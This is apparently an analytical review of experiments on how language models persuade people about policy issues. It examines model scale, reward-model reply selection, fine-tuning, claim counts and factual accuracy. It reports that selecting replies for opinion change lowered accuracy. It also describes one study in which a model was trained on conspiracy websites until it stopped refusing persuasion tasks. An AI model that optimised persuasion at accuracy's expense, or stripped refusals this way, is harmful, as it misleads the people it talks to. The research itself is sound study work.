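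To find out why larger models did better, they scored the messages for length, vocabulary, readability, and moral and emotional language. They also scored "task completion", which asks only three things of a message:

- it is mostly correct in spelling and grammar;
- it is about the assigned issue;
- it argues for the assigned side.

Task completion was the only one of these features that reliably predicted how persuasive a model was. Models scoring 2 or less out of 3 had an estimated persuasive effect of zero, and persuasion rose steeply between 2.5 and 3. Larger models scored higher, and once the researchers adjusted for the score, the link between size and persuasion was close to zero and no longer statistically significant. GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus already had perfect scores, so a larger model could not score higher.

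*Persuasion scale*, Bocconi University's account of the study for general readers, says the link between model size and persuasion disappears after adjusting for task completion. That is a little too strong. Task completion rises with model size, so 24 models aren't enough to separate their effects very well, and size could still have a modest effect even though the result isn't statistically significant. The researchers also hadn't planned this analysis in advance.

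They also didn't count claims. Message length was not a reliable predictor of persuasion, which is slight evidence against the idea that larger models persuade by including more material, but two 200-word messages can contain very different numbers of facts. The two explanations also overlap, because better writing could both increase the number of claims and make the rest of the message more persuasive. A model that can't write a coherent sentence can't make a checkable claim either.

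The 2025 experiments could have tested the coherence explanation in conversation. In experiments 1 and 3, participants answered three questions afterward: whether the messages used correct English, whether they were about the assigned issue, and whether they argued for or against it. These match the three parts of the earlier score, and experiment 1 included all ten chat-tuned models. Hackenburg and colleagues list the questions in their supplement, but they don't report the answers or adjust the gain from scale for them.

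The reported dropout rates fit the idea that the smallest models struggled. Of the people assigned to Qwen1.5-0.5B, 10.6% dropped out before giving their final opinion, compared with 2.6% for Llama-3.1-405B. Frustration with a model that made little sense would produce that pattern, but so would a slow or faulty connection to the model.

Coherence is a less convincing explanation for the gains among larger models. In the single-message experiment, Qwen1.5-7B was about as persuasive as the leading models of the time, but in conversation, Llama-3.1-405B was 3.3 pp more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, a difference well beyond chance. Conversation may be a harder test of coherence, since a model has to stay on the subject for about eight messages and respond sensibly to the other person. Larger models may also be better at answering objections, which three yes-or-no questions about grammar and topic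 wouldn't detect. Added claims could also account for some of the 3.3 pp. But at 0.30 pp per claim, Llama-3.1-405B would have had to make about 11 more claims per conversation than Qwen1.5-7B to account for all of it, and the average for the round was only 3.9.

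## Does training a model to persuade work by adding claims?

Added claims seem to explain only a small part of what persuasion training achieves. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues found that fine-tuning on persuasive conversations made little difference to how persuasive models were. Using a reward model to choose replies made the open Llama models 2.32 percentage points (pp) more persuasive and added 1.15 claims per conversation. Across prompts, persuasion rose by 0.30 pp per additional claim. At that rate, the added claims would account for about 0.35 pp, or 15% of the gain.

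### Two ways to train a persuader

Both methods used conversations from experiment 1 as training data. For fine-tuning, the researchers first discarded conversations with the six weakest chat-tuned models, each of which had persuaded people less than a single 200-word message from GPT-4o. They then predicted each remaining participant's final opinion from their starting opinion, the issue, and characteristics such as age, party and trust in AI. They kept the quarter of conversations in which the participant's final opinion most exceeded the prediction. This left 10,302 conversations, 9,270 for training and the rest for testing. The researchers then trained the chat-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-405B to imitate the training conversations.

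How far someone moves is a crude guide to how good the conversation was, because it depends mostly on the person. Among people who had the same prompt, final opinions varied around the average by about 16 points, even after adjusting for starting opinions (own calculation from the published standard errors). The averages for different prompts typically differed by only about 0.9 points. Many of the "highly persuasive" conversations were therefore probably ordinary ones with people who happened to move a lot.

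The researchers built the reward model by fine-tuning a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations, including both successful and failed attempts to persuade. These probably include some harmless control chats, since experiment 1 had only about 49,000 persuasive conversations by my calculation. The researchers cut each conversation into openings of one turn, two turns, and so on, and trained the model to predict from each opening how far the participant's opinion would have moved by the end.

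The researchers also trained the reward model to predict the participant's next reply, whether the participant gave the latest message a thumbs-up, and how they would rate the conversation for enjoyment, learning, strength of argument and empathy. They added these tasks to keep the model from fitting its training examples too closely. The model scored replies only by the change in opinion it predicted.

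After each message from the participant, the persuading model wrote 12 candidate replies in experiment 2 and 20 in experiment 3, and the participant received the one that the reward model scored highest. This method does not change the persuading model itself.

### How choosing replies can add claims

The reward model's training data probably led it to favor facts, even though it was not explicitly trained to do so. In experiment 1, the prompts that produced more claims usually changed opinions more, so a model that predicts opinion change from the text should tend to score fact-filled replies higher. The reward model was also trained to predict how much people felt they had learned, which may have strengthened this tendency.

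A language model's replies vary by chance, so some of the 12 candidates will contain more claims than others. If scores and claims are even weakly related, picking the top score adds claims. For candidates whose scores and claim counts follow a bell curve, the average increase is:

extra claims per message = correlation × spread × 1.63

The correlation is between a candidate's score and its number of claims, and the spread is the standard deviation of that number among the candidates. The best of 12 random draws lies 1.63 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 20 lies 1.87 above it.

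Suppose the correlation is only 0.25 and the spread is half a claim. Choosing the top reply would then add 0.2 claims per message, or about 1.2 over a conversation of six messages. Both inputs are invented, but the result is close to the 1.15 that the researchers observed, so a weak preference for facts would be enough to explain the increase.

The design also limited how many claims the reward model could add. All the candidates at each turn followed the same prompt, so the reward model could choose among twelve stories but could not replace a story with a list of statistics. Hackenburg and colleagues think a reward model that could choose across prompts would probably persuade better, and it would probably add more claims too.

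### The two-by-two test

In experiment 2, the researchers tested each Llama model with neither method, with each method alone, and with both. The test covered 19,337 conversations, about two thirds of them with the larger model.

| Persuasion training | Llama-3.1-8B (pp) | Llama-3.1-405B (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.93 | 7.64 |
| Fine-tuning | 6.72 | 7.81 |
| Reward model | 8.97 | 9.76 |
| Both | 9.07 | 9.93 |

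Across both models, the reward model added 2.32 pp (95% range 1.89 to 2.75) to the 7.3 pp average for conversations without it. Fine-tuning added 0.26 pp (−0.17 to 0.69), which could easily be chance. The researchers found no sign that combining the two methods changed the effect of either.

Adding a reward model to Llama-3.1-8B increased persuasiveness more than switching to a much larger model did. Without persuasion training, Llama-3.1-405B, which took about 50 times as much computation to pre-train, was 1.7 pp more persuasive than Llama-3.1-8B. The reward model made the small model 3.0 pp more persuasive (own calculations). Hackenburg and colleagues reported in their July 2025 preprint that this made Llama-3.1-8B at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The comparison slightly favors the small model, because a fine-tuned GPT-4o chose its replies.

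According to the paper's abstract, post-training increased persuasiveness "by as much as 51%". This matches the first column of the table, where 8.97 pp is 51% more than 5.93 pp. Filling in the missing answers of people who dropped out gives 8.57 and 5.72 pp, a gain of 50%. For Llama-3.1-405B the gain was 28%, and for the two models together it was 32% (own calculations).

The abstract reports this 51% gain alongside a 27% gain from prompting, but the two figures don't show that persuasion training is nearly twice as effective as a good prompt. The 51% is the gain for one small model with a weak starting point, while the 27% compares the information prompt with the basic prompt across all the experiments. Individual models gained much more than 27% from prompting. In experiment 3, for example, GPT-4.5 was 48% more persuasive under the information prompt than under the other prompts (own calculation).

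### Smaller gains for commercial models

The researchers couldn't fine-tune most of the commercial models, but they could use the reward model to choose among their replies.

| Model | Experiment | Without reward model (pp) | With reward model (pp) | Change (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2 | 8.38 | 8.09 | −0.29 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 2 | 8.55 | 8.40 | −0.15 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2 | 11.44 | 11.50 | +0.06 |
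| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 3 | 8.62 | 8.89 | +0.27 |
| Grok-3 | 3 | 9.05 | 9.66 | +0.61 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 3 | 11.76 | 12.74 | +0.98 |
| GPT-4.5 | 3 | 10.51 | 11.78 | +1.27 |

The average change was −0.08 pp in experiment 2 and +0.80 pp in experiment 3. Experiment 2 had only about 4,000 conversations with commercial models, and its 95% range (−1.05 to 0.88) includes experiment 3's estimate, so the two results don't clearly conflict. Combining the two experiments gives a gain of 0.63 pp.

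Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that commercial post-training makes a model's replies more consistent. If all 20 candidate replies are about equally good, having the reward model pick the best one gains little. In their supplement, they plot how much the reward model's scores varied for each model.

The results for GPT-4o fit this explanation. About two thirds of the persuasive conversations in experiment 1 were with its August 2024 version (own calculation), so the reward model should have been especially accurate at scoring that version's replies. Yet that version gained the least of the four models in experiment 3. A limit on how persuasive any model can be is a less likely reason, because the two models that were already most persuasive gained the most.

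### How much of the gain the added claims explain

The researchers measured four outcomes for each kind of training. "Felt learning" is how strongly participants agreed, on a scale from 0 to 100, that they had learned a lot.

| Training and models | Claims per conversation | Felt learning (points) | Claims rated accurate (pp) | Persuasive effect (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, Llama | +1.15 | +3.28 | −2.22 | +2.32 |
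| Fine-tuning, Llama | +0.42 | +1.24 | +4.89 | +0.26 |
| Reward model, commercial, experiment 2 | +0.11 | +0.24 | −1.20 | −0.08 |
| Reward model, commercial, experiment 3 | +0.32 | +0.80 | −0.30 | +0.80 |

The reward model increased both the number of claims and the persuasive effect more in the Llama conversations than in the commercial models' conversations. The researchers take this as support for the idea that claims drive persuasion.

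But the two gains would move together even if the extra claims persuaded nobody. The more a model's replies vary, the more the reward model can increase every feature associated with a high score, such as facts, clarity or politeness. All of these would rise more for the Llama models than for GPT-4o. The pattern shows that the reward model tends to select replies that are both more persuasive and fuller of claims, but it doesn't show that the claims make them persuasive.

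Multiplying the added claims by the slope across prompts gives a more useful answer (all own calculations):

| | Llama, experiment 2 | Commercial, experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Claims added | 1.15 | 0.32 |
| Expected gain at 0.30 pp per claim | 0.35 pp | 0.10 pp |
| Actual gain | 2.32 pp | 0.80 pp |
| Share explained | 15% | 12% |

The Llama figure is fairly robust. Using the slope from Experiment 2 alone (0.38 pp per claim) raises the share to 19%. Taking the most favourable end of every published range (more claims, a steeper slope and a smaller total gain) raises it only to 26%. The figure for commercial models is much less certain. The increase of 0.32 claims has a 95% range of −0.01 to 0.65, so the true share could be zero, and the most favourable values would put it at about 75%.

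The reward model added 1.15 claims per conversation. For added claims to explain the whole Llama gain, it would have had to add nearly eight, or each added claim would have had to raise persuasion by 2 percentage points, almost seven times the slope across prompts.

This is compatible with the 44% of variation between conditions that claims explained, since that figure also reflects the differences between prompts.

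### Fine-tuning as a test case

Fine-tuning added 0.42 claims per conversation (95% range 0.26 to 0.58) and raised how much people felt they had learned by 1.24 points. Both increases are well beyond chance, but the persuasive effect barely changed.

But the increase in claims was too small for this to count against the explanation. At 0.30 pp per claim, 0.42 extra claims should add about 0.13 pp, and the measured gain of 0.26 pp is consistent with that. An experiment of this size can't distinguish 0.13 pp from zero.

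It can, however, test whether each added claim was worth 2 pp in these conversations. If so, fine-tuning should have added about 0.85 pp (own calculation), which is above the top of its range, 0.69 pp. Given the uncertainty in the reward model's results, a slightly lower value per claim could fit both methods. Still, the two methods' results together make it unlikely that the added claims account for most of the reward model's gain.

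The researchers gave the fine-tuned models no strategy prompt, but gave the other models one of the eight prompts at random. This complicates the comparison, which is between fine-tuning without a strategy and an average over eight prompts, one of which calls for facts. In experiment 2, the eight prompts averaged about 0.5 pp more persuasion and 1.6 more claims than the basic prompt.

The basic prompt is probably the fairer baseline. Compared with it, fine-tuning would have added roughly 2 claims and 0.7 pp, or about 0.36 pp per claim. These figures are this report's own calculations and are approximate, because the published prompt averages include commercial models. But this comparison also gives a value close to the slope across prompts and far below 2 pp.

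Fine-tuning may have done so little because the conversations the models imitated contained few claims. About three quarters of the conversations from which the researchers chose their training set were with GPT-4o (own calculation), which made only about three claims per conversation in the second round of experiment 1. The fine-tuned Llama models also remained less persuasive than GPT-4o. In experiment 2, GPT-4o's effect was 8.55 pp, compared with 7.81 pp for Llama-3.1-405B and 6.72 pp for Llama-3.1-8B.

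Imitating GPT-4o might also explain why fine-tuning made the Llama models more accurate. In experiment 1, the fact-checking model rated 85% of GPT-4o's claims accurate, a higher share than for either Llama model. Some of the improvement may instead come from the prompts, because the comparison group included the information prompt, which lowered the accuracy of several models.

### A later study in which fine-tuning worked

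Fine-tuning can make a model more persuasive, according to Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (October 2026). They started with a version of Llama-3.1-8B that other developers had altered to refuse fewer requests. It still refused to make texts more persuasive, so they trained it on conspiracy websites until it complied. They then fine-tuned it on arguments from a dataset published by the AI company Anthropic.

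The last stage was preference optimization, which uses pairs of arguments for the same claim to train the model to be more likely to produce the more persuasive one. This changes the persuading model itself, whereas the reward model in the 2025 experiments selected among finished replies.

The researchers assigned 835 Americans to one of five groups. Each person read a text on each of ten issues, such as whether to keep the penny in circulation, and gave an opinion before and after. The study reports average changes on its own answer scale, so they can't be compared with percentage points:

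| What participants read | Average change in opinion |
|---|---|
| One-sentence statement of the position | 0.056 |
| Text by the model after conspiracy training | 0.103 |
| Text after conspiracy training and fine-tuning on arguments | 0.178 |
| Text after preference optimization as well | 0.185 |
| Text by GPT-4 | 0.055 |

Fine-tuning on arguments added 0.076, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Most of the benefit was among people who initially disagreed. Preference optimization added almost nothing, possibly because its pairs came from the same dataset and the model had little left to learn from them.

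This is roughly the reverse of the 2025 pattern, in which imitation failed and a method based on comparing replies succeeded. But the studies don't conflict, because their starting points differ too much. A model trained on conspiracy websites may argue badly, and fine-tuning on good arguments may only have repaired that. Dalmiere and colleagues didn't test the original Llama model or a version with only the argument training, so they can't rule this out.

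The result for GPT-4 is also strange because its personalized arguments worked no better than a single sentence, whereas a 200-word message from GPT-4o moved opinion by about 6 percentage points in the 2025 experiments. The study was not preregistered, and its data violated several assumptions of the planned analysis. Still, it suggests that fine-tuning didn't have to fail in 2025. But the researchers didn't count claims, so we can't tell whether the fine-tuned model persuaded people by making more of them.

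### What else the reward model may have selected

At 0.30 pp per claim, about 85% of the reward model's gain for the Llama models remains unexplained. That figure may be too low for these conversations. Without persuasion training, the Llama models made only about four claims per conversation (own estimate from the published averages), and the first few claims may persuade more than later ones. If so, added claims would explain more of the gain.

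Low claim counts probably can't explain the whole gap. One reason is the evidence from fine-tuning. Another is that the commercial models in experiment 3 averaged about nine claims per conversation, so each extra claim should have added less persuasion than it did for the Llama models. But the ratio of persuasion gained to claims added was no lower, at 2.5 pp per claim compared with 2.0 pp for the Llama models (own calculations). The 2.5 pp figure is very imprecise, but it doesn't support the idea that low claim counts are the main reason.

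The reward model may instead have selected replies that were better for reasons unrelated to the number of claims. It could have favored replies that answered the participant's objection, or rejected ones that were muddled or off topic. Rejecting bad replies would help a weak model most, and the gain was indeed larger for Llama-3.1-8B than for Llama-3.1-405B, and larger for both than for the commercial models.

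The reward model didn't work by keeping people talking, since the Llama conversations became slightly shorter, from 6.2 AI messages to 5.8 (own calculation). The reward model may have chosen longer replies, but length alone is unlikely to explain the gain. When Hackenburg and colleagues included the number of claims and the number of words in one analysis of their 2026 experiments, the number of claims was more strongly associated with persuasion.

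The reward model could also have selected more persuasive claims, such as ones that were more surprising or more relevant to the person, which wouldn't show up in a count of claims. Such claims need not be more accurate, because the reward model was trained on whether people changed their minds, not on whether the claims were correct. The share of accurate claims in the Llama conversations fell by 2.22 percentage points. For the commercial models, the changes in accuracy were small enough to be chance, so selecting more persuasive replies doesn't always come with a measurable loss of accuracy.

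There is weak evidence that the reward model tailored replies to individual participants. In half of the conversations in experiment 2, it received details about the participant, including their starting opinion, reasons and politics. This personalization made the Llama models about 0.9 pp more persuasive with the reward model and at most 0.25 pp more persuasive without it. The difference falls just short of statistical significance (own calculation), and the pattern reversed in experiment 3. The reward model also added about 1.9 pp without personal details (own calculation), so personalization can't be the main source of its gain.

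Participants' ratings of how much they had learned support the idea of better claims more than claim counts do. Across prompts, each extra point of felt learning went with 0.40 pp more agreement. In the Llama conversations, the reward model raised felt learning by 3.28 points, which corresponds to 1.3 pp, or 57% of the gain, and the same calculation gives 40% for the commercial models in experiment 3 (own calculations). On this measure, information explains about half of the reward model's gain, compared with 15% or less when every claim counts equally. The true share could lie between the two, because persuasion itself may raise these ratings.

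## Why was one version of GPT-4o more persuasive than another of the same size?

In experiment 3, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 percentage points more persuasive than the August 2024 version and made about three times as many claims. The extra claims probably explain between two fifths and two thirds of its lead, far more than the roughly 15% of the reward model's gain that added claims explain. The rest must come from something else that OpenAI changed.

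### The two versions

Hackenburg and colleagues say the two versions had the same pre-training, though OpenAI has not confirmed this. If they are right, scale can't explain the gap, and comparing the versions is about as close as outsiders can get to a controlled test of a company's post-training. The older version had 5,271 participants who finished, and the newer had 5,348.

The lead of 3.50 pp is slightly more than the 3.19 pp that the scaling line predicts from a hundredfold increase in computation. But that lead includes conversations in which the reward model chose the replies, which helped the newer version more. Without the reward model, the newer version led by 3.15 pp (95% range 2.32 to 3.99). This figure is the fairer comparison because the researchers fitted the scaling line to models without a reward model. So the newer post-training increased persuasion about as much as a hundredfold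 increase in computation would.

The next table gives the results for all four models in the experiment and includes conversations with and without the reward model. "Other prompts" means the average of the seven prompts besides the information prompt.

| Model | Claims, other prompts | Claims, information prompt | Effect, other prompts (pp) | Effect, information prompt (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
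| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 2.9 | 10.9 | 8.52 | 10.37 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 9.4 | 27.8 | 11.84 | 15.37 |
| GPT-4.5 | 8.3 | 22.3 | 10.49 | 15.51 |
| Grok-3 | 13.0 | 35.3 | 9.00 | 11.81 |

The newer GPT-4o made more claims per conversation mainly because it made more in each message, about 1.7 compared with 0.6 for the older version (own calculations). It sent only slightly more messages per conversation, 7.0 compared with 6.6.

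### What the information prompt added

The information prompt added 7.9 claims per conversation for the older GPT-4o and 18.4 for the newer one, a difference of 10.5. Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether differences like this could be due to chance. They used interaction tests, which are tests of whether the effect of one thing (the prompt) depends on another (the model). They planned these tests before collecting the data.

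The prompt added more claims for the newer GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 than for the older GPT-4o, and chance doesn't plausibly explain any of these differences. The results for persuasion are less certain. The next table shows how much larger the prompt's effect was for each model than for the older GPT-4o, and how much extra persuasion the additional claims should have produced at 0.30 pp each (own calculation).

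| Model | Additional claims | Expected extra persuasion (pp) | Actual extra persuasion (pp) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 10.5 | 3.15 | 1.71 | −0.04 to 3.47 |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.1 | 1.82 | 3.15 | 1.35 to 4.94 |
| Grok-3 | 14.3 | 4.28 | 0.95 | −1.41 to 3.31 |

In their methods section, the researchers describe the extra persuasion as statistically significant for both GPT-4.5 and the newer GPT-4o, but their table doesn't quite support this for the newer GPT-4o. If the prompt helped both versions equally, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 6% of the time, just above the usual cutoff of 5%. When the researchers filled in the missing answers of people who dropped out, the figure rose to 12%.

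The result for GPT-4.5 is more certain. In experiment 2, the information prompt again had a larger effect on GPT-4.5 than on the older GPT-4o, adding 4.4 more claims and 2.53 percentage points more persuasion. That experiment had too few conversations with these models to be conclusive on its own, but combining the two experiments gives an extra effect of 3.0 points, with a range of 1.4 to 4.6 (own calculation).

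If only the number of claims mattered, the prompt should have helped Grok-3 most and GPT-4.5 least, but it helped GPT-4.5 most and Grok-3 least. The uncertainty ranges are wide enough that the order of the two OpenAI models could be due to chance, but Grok-3's expected gain of 4.28 percentage points is above the top of the range for its measured gain.

The information prompt multiplied the number of claims by 3.7 for the older GPT-4o, but by only 3.0 for the newer one and 2.7 for both GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 (own calculations). The newer models already made far more claims without the prompt, which roughly tripled each model's default number. OpenAI's post-training therefore seems to have changed how readily GPT-4o offers facts in general, not just when someone asks for them.

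### How much of the lead the claims explain

Multiplying the newer GPT-4o's extra claims by the average slope across prompts gives these shares (all own calculations):

| | Other prompts | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Extra claims in the newer version | 6.5 | 16.9 |
| Expected lead at 0.30 pp per claim | 1.9 pp | 5.1 pp |
| Actual lead | 3.3 pp | 5.0 pp |
| Share explained | 58% | 102% |

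Across all eight prompts, the newer version made 7.8 more claims per conversation. Those extra claims would account for 2.3 percentage points, or two thirds, of its 3.50-point lead in persuasion.

Despite the 102% figure, claims presumably explain only part of the difference under the information prompt. Whatever else made the newer version more persuasive under the other prompts presumably still helped under this one, which leaves less than 5.0 pp for the claims. So 0.30 pp per claim is probably too high for these two models.

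The two versions' own results also suggest that the newer version was more persuasive partly because it made more claims. When given the information prompt instead of the other prompts, the older version gained 0.23 pp for each added claim and the newer version gained 0.19 pp. At those rates, the newer version's extra claims explain 37% to 45% of its lead under the other prompts, 65% to 79% under the information prompt, and roughly half overall (own calculations). However, these rates are imprecise, and they assume that the information prompt increases persuasion only by adding claims.

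The claim counts could be wrong, because the fact-checkers never tested the counting method on the newer version's messages. But a miscount is unlikely to be the main reason that the newer version appears more informative, because people also felt they learned more from it. Their ratings were 5.2 points higher under the other prompts and 7.8 points higher under the information prompt. If each point corresponds to 0.40 percentage points of persuasion, these differences would account for 62% of the newer version's persuasive lead in both cases (own calculation), or less if being persuaded itself raised the ratings.

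### Similar claim counts, different effects

The older GPT-4o with the information prompt made 10.9 claims per conversation, and the newer one without it made 9.4. At 0.30 pp per claim, the older version should have been about 0.4 pp more persuasive. It was 1.5 pp less persuasive, with a 95% range of roughly 0.3 to 2.6 (own calculations). The number of claims therefore doesn't explain the gap of about 1.9 pp between the expected and observed results.

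This comparison isn't perfectly fair, because it sets one prompt against the average of seven others. But that prompt was the most persuasive of the eight, and any benefit from its other instructions would have gone to the older version.

GPT-4.5 and the newer GPT-4o also show that differences in persuasion don't always match differences in claim counts. Under the information prompt, the two models were equally persuasive, although GPT-4.5 made 5.6 fewer claims. Under the other prompts, GPT-4.5 made 1.1 fewer claims but was 1.3 pp less persuasive, about four times the difference expected from the claim counts (own calculation).

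Grok-3 is the most extreme case. Under the other prompts, it made ten more claims per conversation than the older GPT-4o, which should have made it 3.0 pp more persuasive. It was only 0.5 pp more persuasive, a difference small enough to be chance. Grok-3 comes from a different company, xAI, and differs from GPT-4o in pre-training and scale as well as post-training, so there are many possible reasons, such as less relevant claims or a manner that put people off. Whatever the reason, a model can evidently be trained to make many more claims without becoming much more persuasive.

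### The cost in accuracy

The newer GPT-4o was less accurate. Without the reward model, the fact-checking model rated 76% of its claims accurate, compared with 89% for the older version, a drop of 12.53 percentage points. The information prompt lowered accuracy for every model, but by very different amounts:

| Model | Claims rated accurate, other prompts | Claims rated accurate, information prompt |
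|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 90% | 84% |
| GPT-4.5 | 82% | 72% |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 78% | 62% |
| Grok-3 | 73% | 45% |

In both columns, the models that made more claims got a smaller share of them right. A model that makes 28 claims in a seven-message conversation may run out of facts it can state accurately.

Under the information prompt, the newer GPT-4o made about 17 accurate claims per conversation, compared with about 9 for the older version, even though a smaller share of its claims were accurate. It also made between 10 and 11 inaccurate claims, compared with fewer than 2 for the older version. These counts are this report's own calculations, and they are approximate because the published percentages are averages over conversations.

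The gaps between models are more reliable than the percentages. GPT-4.5's accuracy rose from 70% in experiment 2 to 81% in experiment 3, and the older GPT-4o's rose from 80% to 89%, even though both experiments used the same issues and the same eight prompts. Something about the conversations or the fact-checking must have changed. Experiment 3 tested both GPT-4o versions, so that change can't explain the difference between them.

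### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI has said little about how it trained the newer version. According to *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2025), a post on its developer forum, the company said the March update made GPT-4o follow instructions more accurately, write more clearly and naturally, give more concise answers and use fewer emojis. The software developer Simon Willison complained in *GPT-4o got another update in ChatGPT* (2025) that the release notes amounted to a single tweet. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o again a month later, The Decoder's *ChatGPT gets an update* (2025) noted that "as usual" there was no official changelog.

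None of these descriptions mentions facts, evidence or persuasion. They also cover only the latest update, although the two versions are more than seven months apart. People on the forum were comparing the March update with one from January. OpenAI may also have trained the newer version on more recent text, in which case the two would differ in more than post-training.

The changes OpenAI announced could have made the model more persuasive without adding claims. Clearer writing is easier to follow, and a more natural tone may make people more willing to listen. Following instructions better could also matter, because most of the persuasion prompts are long lists of requests. According to the announcement Willison quotes, the update particularly helped with "prompts containing multiple requests". Message length may also have changed, but the published conversation statistics give the number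 of messages, not the number of words.

OpenAI released another GPT-4o update on April 25, 2025, during experiment 3, which ran from April 17 to May 9. The update probably didn't affect the results. According to Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025), it was at first available only in ChatGPT and not to outside developers.

The biggest limitation of this comparison is that it covers only one pair of models. The only other pair with the same pre-training is the two versions of Qwen1.5-72B, and their claims haven't been counted, so it isn't yet known whether added claims explain a similar share of that gap. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The notes also list later style updates to existing models, including one in May 2026 that made overly long replies from GPT-5.5 Instant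 less common. Researchers could repeat the comparison with the versions before and after such an update.

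## Is it the claims themselves or something that comes with them?

Making more claims probably does make an AI model more persuasive, but the experiments can't show by how much. Whatever adds claims also changes a conversation in other ways, and some of those changes affect persuasion. In experiment 3, for example, three prompts each produced about 12 claims per conversation, yet their persuasive effects differed by up to 2.8 percentage points, which is as much as the information prompt gained over the basic prompt.

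### What random assignment leaves open

The information prompt includes more than a request for extra facts, so randomly assigning prompts doesn't isolate the effect of claims. Hackenburg and colleagues also told the model to lead with its most compelling evidence, choose facts the participant probably didn't know, use analogies, build a logical case instead of appealing to emotion, and present its information "clearly and authoritatively". An analogy or a firm tone might persuade people without adding claims.

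Comparing averages for whole prompts keeps talkative participants from distorting the slope of 0.30 percentage points per claim. But that slope measures the effect of a claim only if the other things the prompts change either don't affect opinion or affect it in ways unrelated to the number of claims.

A trial of eight diets would have the same problem. Suppose researchers assign people to the diets at random and find that blood pressure falls most on the diets with the least salt. The diets caused the difference, but the low-salt diets may also contain more vegetables, so the researchers can't tell whether less salt or more vegetables lowered blood pressure.

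Researchers can instead measure the number of claims and adjust for it statistically. Hackenburg and colleagues did this in their 2026 experiments, where AI models were 4 to 8 pp more persuasive than different groups of human persuaders. After the adjustment, the difference between AI and humans was not statistically significant. The remaining gap was 0.9 pp in one version of the analysis and 1.4 pp in the opposite direction in another.

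That method also needs an assumption, sequential ignorability, which here means that nothing missing from the analysis affects both the number of claims and persuasion. This is a strong assumption, because a debater who knows a subject well will cite more facts and probably also answer objections better, and the analysis would count the effects of both as effects of the claims.

### Same number of claims, different effects

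The eight prompts offer a way to check the first assumption. If prompts persuaded people only through the number of claims, and every claim were worth the same, then comparing any prompt with the basic one should give roughly the same value per claim. In experiment 3, the comparisons come out like this:

| Prompt | Claims compared with the basic prompt | Persuasive effect compared with the basic prompt (pp) | Implied value of one claim (pp, own calculation) |
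|---|---|---|---|
| Information | +17.5 | +2.81 | 0.16 |
| Mixed | +8.1 | +1.87 | 0.23 |
| Debate | +8.4 | +1.16 | 0.14 |
| Norms | +7.6 | −0.91 | −0.12 |
| Storytelling | +2.6 | −0.80 | −0.31 |
| Moral reframing | −2.2 | −1.82 | 0.81 |
| Deep canvassing | −2.0 | −3.47 | 1.76 |

The values per claim differ by far more than chance could explain. Given the published uncertainty in the persuasive effects, the value is between about 1.3 and 2.2 pp for deep canvassing and between about 0.1 and 0.2 pp for the information prompt (own calculations). Making two fewer claims is unlikely to explain a 3.5 pp drop in persuasion by itself. Deep canvassing puts listening before arguing, so the model probably also spends less of the conversation arguing.

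Diminishing returns could explain part of this pattern, because the two highest values come from the prompts with the fewest claims. But they can't explain why prompts with nearly equal numbers of claims had different effects. The mixed, debate and norms prompts produced 12.4, 12.8 and 12.0 claims, but the mixed prompt was 2.8 pp more persuasive than the norms prompt. The norms prompt was also the least persuasive of these three in every other round, though by smaller margins.

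So the assumption fails in its strict form. The looser form, in which the other differences between prompts are unrelated to claims, holds up better. If the information prompt's extra instructions explained the association, leaving that prompt out should weaken it. But an ordinary straight-line fit to the other seven prompts across all four rounds gives 0.34 pp per claim, slightly more than the 0.30 pp for all eight, so the association doesn't depend on that prompt. Leaving out deep canvassing and moral reframing instead lowers the slope to 0.24 pp (own calculations), so some of the steepness comes from these two prompts, under which the models may have argued less.

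Models can also persuade people with very few claims. Deep canvassing never averaged more than 2.5 claims per conversation but still moved opinion by about 6.8 pp. At 0.30 pp each, the 5.6 claims in an average conversation would account for only 1.7 pp of the average 9.4 pp effect (own calculations). The first one or two claims may add more than 0.30 pp each, but an argument can also persuade without making any checkable claims. Claims could still explain much of the difference between two models, even if most of each model's effect comes from something else.

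### Making AI write at human length and speed

The 2026 experiments came closer to changing the number of claims directly. In the first, elite competitive debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds to reply, while the AI models wrote 294 words and replied in under a second. In the second, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned some participants to an AI limited to roughly the debaters' length and speed. The limited and unlimited versions both received the information prompt, so the strategy stayed the same.

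The delay was easy to impose. The researchers drew each waiting time at random from a distribution centred on about 92 seconds. Length was harder, because some models regularly wrote more than the prompt allowed and others wrote less. The researchers therefore reset each model's target every day:

new target = (debaters' average − share of conversations collected × model's average so far) ÷ share still to collect

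Suppose the debaters' average is 51 words, and a model has averaged 60 words over the first 40% of its conversations. Its new target is (51 − 0.4 × 60) ÷ 0.6, or 45 words, which would bring its final average down to 51. In practice, the restricted models averaged 55 words.

The restriction cut the number of claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and the AI became 4.2 percentage points less persuasive (95% range 2.8 to 5.5). Its lead over the debaters, who by then had received about eight hours of coaching, fell from 4.1 points to zero. Conversations lasted 6.4 turns with the restricted AI and 6.5 with the unrestricted one, so people leaving early doesn't explain the drop in persuasiveness.

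This is good evidence that something about long, fast messages persuades people. If the lost claims were the entire reason, each was worth about 0.17 pp (own calculation). But shorter messages and longer delays could each have reduced persuasion for other reasons. The models wrote 81% fewer words and made 68% fewer claims, so they also had less room to explain a claim, connect it to the policy or answer an objection. Participants would also have spent nearly ten minutes waiting for replies over 6.4 turns (own calculations). No group got long messages slowly or short messages quickly, so the experiment can't separate the effects of length and speed.

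Participants' ratings give some idea of what the restriction took away. On scales from 0 to 100, it changed them as follows:

| Rating | Change under the restriction (points) |
|---|---|
| Strength of the partner's arguments | about −11.8 |
| How much the participant learned | about −11.8 |
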